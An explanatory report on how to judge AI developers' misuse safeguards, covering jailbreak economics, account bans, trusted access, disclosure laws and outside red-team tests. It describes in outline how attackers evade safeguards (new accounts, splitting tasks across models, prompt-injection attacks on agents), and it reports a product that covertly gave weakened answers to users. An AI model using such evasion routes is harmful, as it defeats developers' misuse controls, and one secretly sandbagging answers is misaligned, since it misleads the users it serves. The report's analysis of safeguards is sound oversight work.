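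Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not meet CB-2, and much of its evidence comes from experts who worked with the model. Biology experts gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for how much it would help, where 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. The model made scaling errors, guessed at figures and rarely produced new ideas.

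Another of Anthropic's exercises is less reassuring. Five biologists, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two were plant disease specialists and three were generalists. The graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. This does not show that Mythos 5.1 meets CB-2, because the specialists were not world-leading and the task was defensive. But it suggests that the model is closer to CB-2 than the expert scores imply, and Anthropic says it holds its judgement "with some uncertainty".

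The conclusion also depends on how the threshold is worded. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the threshold for new weapons used to cover a model that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, but now covers one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may give those attackers significant help but do not meet the new definition. A reader who thinks the old threshold was right could therefore reject the conclusion without disputing any test results. Mowshowitz considers the new definition a reasonable main scenario but worries that it leaves out other routes to a weapon.

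Some outside researchers think models become dangerous at a lower level of capability than developers do. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models of that time could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. If they are right, the case for releasing today's more capable models depends heavily on the safeguards.

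Threshold names can't be used to compare companies' models, because each company defines its thresholds differently. Astra is "Critical" in cyber, a level OpenAI defines as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Mythos 5.1 is in Anthropic's Tier 1, and Tier 2 requires running entire operations. A model could meet the definition of Critical and still fall short of Tier 2, so the labels don't show that Astra is more dangerous. Even in the lower tier, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on known flaws in an old version of Firefox with the browser's outer defences removed, and Anthropic added cyber safeguards.

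### Does an attacker need repeated help?

OpenAI accepts that its biology safeguards will miss some harmful requests because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help. If so, refusals, blocks and bans can stop the attacker's project even though each sometimes fails.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this premise. Suppose an attacker needs *k* harmful answers. Each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each blocked attempt leads to a ban with probability *b*. If the attempt is blocked without a ban, the attacker tries again. The chance of getting one answer before a ban is *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*), so the chance of getting all of them is

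P(finish) = (p ÷ (p + (1 − p)b))ᵏ

The next table uses invented values for illustration, with *k* set at 20. It does not estimate the risk from any real model.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Ban after 0.1% of blocks | Ban after 1% of blocks | Ban after 10% of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 38% | 0.03% | Almost zero |
| 10% | 84% | 18% | 0.0003% |
| 50% | 98% | 82% | 15% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 98% | 80% |

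If 1% of blocks lead to a ban, an attacker who succeeds on 2% of attempts has almost no chance of getting 20 answers. An attacker whose jailbreak works 90% of the time will almost certainly get them, because they would run into only about two blocks along the way. The need for repeated help therefore offers real protection against clumsy attackers but very little against someone with a reliable universal jailbreak.

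The number of answers an attacker needs matters just as much. In the 2% row, with bans after 1% of blocks, an attacker has a 14% chance of finishing if they need five answers instead of 20, and a 67% chance if they need only one.

OpenAI's premise is plausible for the case it addresses, a novice trying to make a known pathogen. A novice would probably have to keep coming back to the model, because laboratory work goes wrong in ways that a written plan can't anticipate. Anthropic's testers also found that the model's first plans were too optimistic and that users without the expertise to challenge its errors tended to carry them forward. But an expert might need only one missing idea. In cybersecurity, a single answer could be enough, because an attacker can copy and reuse a working exploit.

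Two common tactics also weaken the premise, and the first is opening new accounts. In the formula, a ban ends the attack, but a real attacker can keep the answers already obtained and continue from another account. If 2% of attempts succeed and 1% of blocked attempts lead to a ban, collecting 20 answers would take about 1,000 attempts and use up about ten accounts. A patient attacker who can keep opening accounts is therefore nearly certain to succeed, compared with the 0.03% chance from the formula.

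The second tactic is to combine models. If another company's model supplies 15 of the 20 answers, the attacker needs only five from the protected one. Testers got four working exploits this way, by giving Fable 5.1 harmless-looking pieces of a task and a weaker model the rest. OpenAI includes both tactics in its cyber threat model, which covers workflows split across sessions, accounts, products and tools.

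The formula is too pessimistic in other respects. The chance of a ban should rise as an account accumulates blocks, since hundreds of blocks are far more suspicious than one. The developer may also find harmful answers by reviewing conversations that its filters let through. If each successful attempt carried a 5% chance of a ban afterwards, the 98% in the bottom row would fall to about 37%. Reviewing answered requests is therefore especially valuable against a good jailbreak, because few of its requests are blocked.

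### Account enforcement

The developers' arguments depend on catching misuse, but neither card gives the figures needed to estimate *b*. OpenAI says it may respond to a risky account with closer monitoring, stricter blocking, an invitation to apply for trusted access, loss of some capabilities, suspension or a ban. It does not report how often it uses each response or how long it takes to act.

Banning an account after a single block would be a mistake, since most flags on ordinary traffic are false alarms. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to higher-risk accounts, which rules out most dual-use cyber help. This is a useful intermediate step because it restricts an innocent user less than a ban does. It lowers *p* in the formula for a suspicious account while leaving the account open.

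Enforcement is harder when users reach the model through another company's product. If a tutoring app serves thousands of people through one API account, banning that account would cut them all off. OpenAI lets its business customers attach an identifier to each user's traffic so that OpenAI can act against one person. This protection depends on customers sending the identifiers and on users being unable to get new ones easily.

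Developers also publish accounts of misuse they have stopped. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including cyber operations and biological misuse. Only one, a case of illicit distillation, involved Fable or Mythos models. This is mildly encouraging, but Fable was publicly available for only about two of those nine months. The report can also include only misuse that Anthropic noticed, so it doesn't show what share of attackers Anthropic catches.

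For judging residual risk, the relevant response time starts when the misuse begins rather than when the developer learns of it. The Next Web describes a case in which contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. Anthropic closed off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip. By then, the contractors had been able to use the models for several weeks, including about two weeks with Mythos Preview and no blocking biology classifiers.

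### Trusted access

Users with trusted access face much weaker safeguards. OpenAI's results for Daybreak Blue, its programme for cyber defenders, show the size of the difference.

| Share of tasks Astra completed | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit, to show that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

These tasks are meant to represent legitimate work, so the higher figures suggest that defenders can get more done. But for someone who steals an approved user's login, the main obstacles left are account security, monitoring and the remaining blocks. OpenAI therefore requires individual members to turn on stronger account security and keeps some limits in place. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of arbitrary cyber tasks.

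A complete argument has to cover approved users separately. A card should explain how the developer checks their identity and purpose, how it monitors them after approval, and what happens when they go beyond the agreed work. OpenAI includes stolen accounts and use outside the approved scope in its threat model, but it does not publish how many users it has approved, what share of applicants it rejects or how many approvals it has withdrawn.

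### The premise that the safeguards are switched on

A developer may leave a premise unstated because it seems obvious. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on biology classifiers that were supposed to protect its most capable models. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 those classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test the models.

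About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these users, but Anthropic admits that many of the vendors' checks could not have kept out even an attacker with basic technical training. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so flagged conversations did not reach reviewers.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few were potentially dual-use. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

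Even so, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely. That was the right lesson, because a classifier with excellent recall on a test set still stops nothing on a route where it isn't running. The results in a safeguards section would not have revealed this problem, because the tests measure the safeguards where the developer has turned them on. A reader can at least check whether the card lists every group with access, including staff, contractors, testers and business customers, and the safeguards that apply to each.

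The change of rating also shows how loosely developers define their risk ratings. Mowshowitz notes that no strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium" risk, and he would have leaned towards "medium" for the separate risk from misaligned models. Without strict definitions, a reader can't tell how much the risk must rise to change the label, or whether a given label should stop a release.

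### What developers withhold

OpenAI leaves details that might help attackers out of its public summary. It also keeps its three biological scenarios private, though it shared them with selected outside experts. Both decisions are reasonable, because a detailed account of which pathogen worried the company most, and which step was hardest to block, could help someone plan an attack.

In an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave two reasons for removing text: it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. The second reason warrants more scepticism because the company is weighing its own commercial interest against the public's. An early Anthropic risk report lists one entry in its contents only as "Appendix redacted", so readers cannot tell what the appendix was about.

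Outside reviewers sometimes see material that the public does not. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, drew on a version of Anthropic's February report with five passages that the public version lacks. METR tries to say where private evidence influenced its conclusions, which helps readers who trust it. But METR was examining automated research, so it did not check the misuse safeguards.

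When a company withholds evidence, outsiders may be unable to test an important claim. Anthropic said that its production safeguards would have prevented three incidents involving its models' own behaviour. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, replied in a letter that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate this claim while the company withheld the logs.

Much of the information readers need would be of little use to an attacker because it would not explain how to get past a filter. For example, a developer could publish the median time between an account's first harmful request and the account's restriction, the share of test accounts that its investigators caught, or the range of hours testers needed to find a jailbreak.

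### Finding an unsupported premise

The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 principles for evaluating misuse safeguards offer a useful order for checking an argument. A developer should state what the safeguards have to achieve, describe how they will achieve it, collect evidence, plan how to keep checking after release, and then justify why this is enough.

Judged by those steps, the Astra and Fable 5.1 cards are strongest on evidence and weakest on stating requirements. OpenAI wants a universal jailbreak to take considerable time and effort to find, but it does not say how many hours would be too few. A developer that sets no requirement in advance can describe almost any red-team result as good enough.

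*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) shows how a developer could connect the evidence to the conclusion. In its hypothetical case, the developer uses red-teaming to estimate how much effort evading the safeguards takes. The developer then uses that estimate to model how much the extra effort would discourage or prevent misuse, and updates the result as new evidence arrives after release. The inputs would be uncertain, but outsiders could see them and check whether the conclusion still held when they changed them.

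An outsider can do a rougher version of this with any card. For each premise, they can check whether the developer supports it with a test, a reason or only an assertion, and then whether the conclusion would still hold if the premise were false.

OpenAI argues that a novice would need repeated help because laboratory work requires a lot of troubleshooting, but it cites no experiment showing how many answers that would take. If one answer were enough, the biology argument would be much weaker, because OpenAI's monitor for the previous model family missed about 5% of the cases in a difficult test. A useful experiment would give novices a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty, limit them to one, five or 20 answers, and compare how many finish.

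The argument that Fable 5.1's remaining cyber risk is acceptable would fail without the premise that jailbreaks are extremely difficult, because the underlying model is Mythos 5.1, the strongest cyber model Anthropic had released. Anthropic supports this premise with tests, though the human testing was short.

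## Checking what the developer had to disclose and what it changed later

So far, developers have had no duty to publish figures such as classifier recall in a system card. One set of international promises, two state laws and a European code cover the largest developers, but none of them requires a public refusal rate or figure for a misuse classifier. They do require other things, some of which only a regulator sees.

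### The Seoul commitments and two disputed releases

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining when it would consider a risk intolerable and how it would keep risks below that level, and to be open about how it applied the framework. A company could withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information to an extent the public benefit didn't justify. The commitments set no deadline for reporting on a new model.

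Two releases in spring 2025 showed how much discretion this left developers. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental and that a card would come with general availability. The card was short, and outside experts complained that it contained too little about severe risks. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, which Google denied. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

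Both explanations depended on a label the company had chosen itself, "experimental" in one case and "not frontier" in the other. California has since written its own definitions into law.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has an unofficial copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act defines a frontier model as a broad, general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A company can't avoid the duty to disclose by calling such a model minor, but outsiders rarely know how much computing a developer used.

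The duty applies when the developer makes the model available for others to use. The act exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A company might argue that an "experimental" release is exempt, but that argument would be weak for a product open to the general public.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a model, with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card can serve as the report.

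Under this law, harm is "catastrophic" only if the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon qualifies. A cyberattack qualifies only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so the definition appears to exclude attacks that a criminal carries out personally after asking the model for an exploit. It also excludes self-harm, disordered eating and election misinformation. Anthropic could therefore drop most of the "Safeguards and harmlessness" chapter in the Fable 5.1 card without breaking this law.

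The ban on false statements may be more useful to readers than the list of required contents. The act bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. It doesn't require a developer to publish the recall of its biology classifiers, but a developer that publishes a figure takes on some legal risk if the figure is wrong. Developers may redact text to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. If they do, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

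Other reports go only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. These documents are exempt from public records requests, but the office will publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year from 2027.

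The definition of an incident also leaves out much that is relevant to misuse. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A newly discovered universal jailbreak is not an incident if nobody has yet used it to cause catastrophic harm. A failure to run the biology classifiers on a group of users for months, as happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms, is not an incident by itself either.

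New York's list of what developers must publish repeats California's almost word for word. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026) in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. They add that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act, so the details may change.

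### What the European Commission receives

The EU's rules come closest to what a careful reader would ask for, but the fullest answers go to officials. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a company sends a Model Report to the Commission's AI Office before it puts a model on the market. The report has to include:

- the system prompt, and the topics on which the company wants the model to refuse
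- the versions on offer and how their safeguards differ
- a detailed case for why the risk is acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that case would fail
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do
- all evaluation results that bear on the major risks, with the scoring method and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test
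- every safety measure and its limitations

Several of these would fill gaps in the public cards. For example, a reader could learn a good deal about how strict the grader was from five random answers to a biology refusal test. The list of conditions under which the safety case fails would show which premises matter most.

The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and leaves the developer to show that they are. It does not specifically require refusal rates or classifier recall. A recall figure a company had already measured would probably belong among the relevant results, but the public might not see it, because companies publish only a summarised version, only where that is needed to assess or reduce the risk, and can remove sensitive details.

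Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, the law behind it (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models by demanding information, obtaining access to a model or ordering a recall. So it can ask for classifier figures in a particular case, even though no rule requires every developer to report them. For models already on the market when the rules began in August 2025, enforcement starts in 2027.

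| | What the public gets | What only officials or trusted bodies get | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Safety framework and information on how the company applies it | Details too sensitive to publish | Voluntary |
| California | Framework, plus a transparency report with each new frontier model | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | In force |
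| New York | Nearly the same as California | Nearly the same, with faster incident reports | Begins 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code | A summary, where needed | The full Model Report | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is enforceable |

### The hidden limit in Fable 5

A developer can also cause an outcry by disclosing more than any of these rules clearly requires. Anthropic announced a limit on requests for help with building frontier language models in the card it published with Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its examples were systems for the first, largest stage of training, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design.

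Fable 5 openly passed flagged cybersecurity and biology requests to another model, but it would still answer requests about AI development, less effectively and without the user knowing. Willison quoted the card's three methods for weakening these answers. Anthropic could change the prompt before the model received it, add a "steering vector" to push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or apply a small set of extra trained weights.

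Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations could still see a large share of their requests affected. If they sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for nearly all the affected requests, at least 30% of their requests would get a weakened answer (0.03 ÷ 0.1). The share would be lower if they were heavier users than average, as AI developers may well be.

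Anthropic's reasons for the limit were separate from its reasons for hiding it. In the card, it argued that recent models could speed up AI development, that its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models, and that enforcing this ban through safeguards would avoid helping the companies most willing to ignore it. In the revised card, Anthropic linked the limit to a concern in its February risk report that it might speed up other developers whose models posed similar risks but had weaker safeguards, though it was still uncertain how severe this risk was. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a spokesperson added that the company did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their chips and so erode an American advantage.

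*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained the secrecy as a matter of speed. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives.

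This argument has some merit, since attackers do learn from being told when a filter has blocked them. But the same is true in cybersecurity and biology, where Anthropic accepted visible safeguards from the start. Secrecy also removes the main way of finding false positives, because users can't complain about a safeguard if they don't know it has acted. Nobody outside Anthropic could therefore have checked the claim that there were "very few".

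Critics objected to different parts of the policy. Jonathon Ready, the developer whose post Willison had linked to, worried that if Claude gave him bad advice on an AI component, he could not tell whether the model had made a mistake, the problem had no solution or a hidden policy had taken effect. He also doubted that "frontier" work was clearly distinct from other work, because ordinary companies now train models too. He had trained one to rank results in his own travel app.

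Others objected to the limit itself. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai, who argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried about the limit's effect on work applying AI to cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

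Within about a day, Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible, apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go visibly to Claude Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. The company also warned of more false positives while it refined the new classifiers, which fits its earlier claim that a hidden safeguard could be narrower. The change addressed Ready's complaint about diagnosis but not Howard's, because the restriction stayed. Willison wrote that dropping the restriction entirely would have been much better.

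Ordinary safeguards tests would have had trouble detecting the original version. A deliberately poor answer is not a refusal, so it does not change the model's over-refusal rate. A capability test might show a lower score on the affected tasks, but not the cause. Outsiders learned of the limit because Anthropic disclosed it, which is a reason to read the description of the safeguards as closely as the results.

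### How to read a change log

Anthropic published the revised card on 11 June with a dated change log at the front. The new safeguard is the last item under that date, below notes on formatting and American spelling. It is the only item in the log that records a change to the product, and the rest correct or tidy the document.

OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card on three dates in September 2026. Together, the two logs contain most kinds of edit a reader will see.

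| What changed | Example | What the reader should do |
|---|---|---|
| The product | Fable 5, 11 June: visible fallback replaces the hidden limit | Stop relying on the old description |
| A result | Astra, 22 September: new HealthBench scores after a misconfigured test | Replace the old figures |
| A label | Fable 5, 11 June: "Mythos" becomes "Fable" on several charts | Check again which safeguards were on |
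| A test | Astra, 22 September: updated versions of some alignment tests | Compare only results from the same version |
| The interpretation | Astra, 9 September: a longer account of what the alignment tests cannot show | Reread the conclusion, even if the scores are the same |
| The coverage | Astra, 22 and 29 September: appendices on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and a product called dots | See whether the new product has its own tests |

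None of OpenAI's log entries mentions a change to Astra's own refusal scores, jailbreak results or misuse classifiers, so the log gives no reason to discard figures taken from the 3 September version. But a customer considering dots, which are always-on agents powered by Astra, needs the later appendix, because the refusal tests used the bare model and not an agent that runs all the time.

A change log may not show the original content. OpenAI's entry on HealthBench gives the reason for the correction but not the old scores. On 9 September the company also removed a chart comparing how often models reason about being graded or monitored, saying the removal would reduce confusion. Anyone who plans to cite a card should save a dated copy, because the page may change within a week.

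Small edits can also be easy to misread. On 25 June, Anthropic corrected the summary of the Fable 5 card to match the detailed chapter, changing the risk from misaligned behaviour from "low" to "very low". This correction could be mistaken for growing confidence. Anthropic later raised its rating of this risk from very low to low in the Fable 5.1 card, citing incidents during its cybersecurity evaluations. A reader who had only the June card, even in its corrected form, would have the older and more favourable judgement.

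### Changes that come without a new card

A card describes a system on a particular date, and the developer can change parts of that system later. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier in August, two months after the card came out. OpenAI says it continues to adjust safeguards after launch. It also notes that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it first released.

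The law does little to keep the public document current. California requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide when a modification is large enough. A new classifier or system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it probably would not trigger a report. Companies that follow the EU Code must keep their Model Reports up to date, but they send those updates to the AI Office.

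People also continue to cite old versions of a card. On 27 November 2026, more than five months after Anthropic withdrew the hidden limit, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* (2026) described it in the present tense, citing the card of 9 June. The article matched the card's original wording but not the product then in use.

Before relying on a card, readers should therefore check when it was last revised and look for later announcements about the model's classifiers, system prompt and access rules. A business that retests its own service should save the full answers as well as the refusal count, because a safeguard like the one Anthropic first built into Fable 5 makes answers worse without causing refusals.

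## Checking the card against outside tests and reviews

A developer chooses the tests in its card, grades most of them and writes the conclusions. People outside the company can catch mistakes in all three, but they differ in how much they can see and how freely they can report it. Evaluators usually have to accept conditions to get access to unreleased models or private data, and those who accept none usually see only the public product and the published documents.

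| Who checks | What they usually work from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Released models, and some unreleased ones | They may publish only part of what they find |
| Evaluators working with the developer | Unreleased models and private data | The developer may edit or redact the text |
| Academics and independent testers | The public product or downloadable weights | They see little of how the safeguards work |
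| Scorecards | Published documents | They can't tell whether a company keeps its promises |
| Commentators | The card itself | They rarely run tests of their own |

### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models from many developers. In December 2025, a UK government summary of two years of the British institute's work said that safeguards were improving, but that testers could still get past every system's safeguards in some way and that protection varied between companies. This supports OpenAI's and Anthropic's admissions that no model resists every jailbreak, but it is too general to confirm the claims in any one card.

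In 2025 CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, tested DeepSeek's models with a common jailbreak. NIST reported that the most secure of them, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. In its own paper, DeepSeek had rated R1 without its filter as moderately safe. CAISI's result is much worse, but it doesn't directly contradict that rating, because CAISI used a jailbreak on an updated version of R1.

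The configuration matters here too. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models from their weights on its own machines, but that is unlikely for two of the comparison models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, whose weights are private. If CAISI used an API for those two, filters around them could account for part of the gap between DeepSeek and the American models. TechRepublic's figures, 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models, also differ from NIST's, which is a good reason to look up the original report of any outside test.

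In July 2026, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. In part of the assessment, testers measured how often hidden instructions could take over an agent. They tried 31 public attacks on a practice set of scenarios, picked the one that worked best for each model and task, and measured its success rate on a fresh set.

The fresh set helps testers avoid the common error of mistaking a lucky score for a strong attack. Suppose all 31 attacks have a true success rate of 10%, and testers try each one on 20 scenarios. The chance that at least one attack will succeed on five or more scenarios is about 75%. Reporting that attack's score of 25% or higher would make the model look far weaker than it is.

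GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks less well than closed American models. It may have been more robust than other Chinese open-weight models, but NIST (2026) warns that anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can get around its safeguards. Z.ai had reported no agent security results for CAISI to check, so CAISI's tests supplied the missing information.

The two institutes also jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model. According to CAISI, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code, on any of 41 browser tasks, while the most capable comparison models did so on an average of 20. But TechInformed reports that the testers had switched off the system-level safeguards around the closed American models. The average of 20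 therefore measures what those models can do rather than what a member of the public could get from them.

### Why the US government suspended Fable 5

The export-control directive of 12 June 2026 is the clearest case of a government disagreeing with a developer about the developer's safeguards. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

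According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the national security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but said it had received only verbal evidence. Fortune (2026) also attributed the order to fears that users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic then worked with the government on a classifier that blocks the reported technique, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The next day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Miami Herald). This evidence shows that the safeguards were at issue, but the detailed account of what went wrong comes from Anthropic.

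Anthropic had said at launch that narrow jailbreaks would exist and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually, so the bypass did not contradict its claims. According to Anthropic, the bypass also provided little that weaker models could not. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the single demonstration exploit in the report. Anthropic did not report a comparison with weaker models for the four exploits that Trajectory Labs completed with some help from Fable 5.1.

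Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new release. If other models could do the same thing, as Anthropic claimed, the argument is strong, because attackers could still use those models after Fable 5 was withdrawn. The government evidently weighed the risk differently. Officials with the power to stop a release can remain unconvinced even when the card describes the safeguards accurately.

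Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That would be valuable support, but it is Anthropic's summary of a government test and includes no figures. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one did.

### Tests of the public product

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four models under identical conditions. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help from each model with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

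Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Attacks succeeded against both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Costs varied by a factor of more than a hundred, so if $14,000 is the top of the range, the weakest model cost less than $140 to jailbreak.

The test partly confirms Anthropic's claim that Fable's cyber safeguards are "extremely difficult, though not impossible" to defeat. They were harder to defeat than those of two competitors, but $14,000 is a small sum for the well-resourced teams in Anthropic's own threat model, and the test did not establish how much more an attacker would need. The leaderboard also shows that outsiders could cheaply break the safeguards on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Readers could not have learned this from the model's card, which reports safety results as changes from an earlier model.

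The UK institute developed a cyber jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours. This could still be consistent with FAR.AI's result if the jailbreak was not universal or if the institute's testers were more skilled. An estimate in dollars also depends on how the testers price expert time.

Academic groups can run larger tests on the same public products. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests and found that all three resisted most attacks.

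Outsiders can also find drawbacks that a card understates, as Artificial Analysis and Vals AI did when they ran into Fable 5's fallback on science questions. But the developer's terms determine who can test the model. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, partly so that it can investigate jailbreaks. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps the questions in its reasoning tests secret, declined to run its verified tests on those terms, so readers don't have that independent result.

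### How scorecards turn documents into grades

A scorecard lists things a good developer should do or publish, awards points for each, and computes a weighted total. This reduces many documents to a number or a letter, which is convenient for an investor or journalist who will not read a 200-page card.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) applied this method to the safety frameworks of 12 companies. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each of their 780 scores with quotations and reasons, so readers can dispute one score without rejecting the rest.

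Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The team also calculated that a company matching the best score on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have improved a good deal by adopting practices already in use at other companies.

Every company in the study scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The Astra and Fable 5.1 cards have a similar weakness, since they do not specify how long a jailbreak should take to find. The companies have had time to revise their frameworks since the study, so the ranking may have changed.

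Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that companies may not do what they have written. On such a scorecard, a developer that promises to measure its classifier's recall and finds that it is 70% would do better than one that promises nothing but has a classifier with 95% recall.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on whether they have published each of 100 items about how they build, describe and distribute a model. In the December 2025 edition, IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14. IBM's score is good evidence that customers can find information about its models, but not that the models refuse dangerous requests. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, but the researchers had also changed the items, so the drop may overstate how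 much more secretive companies became.

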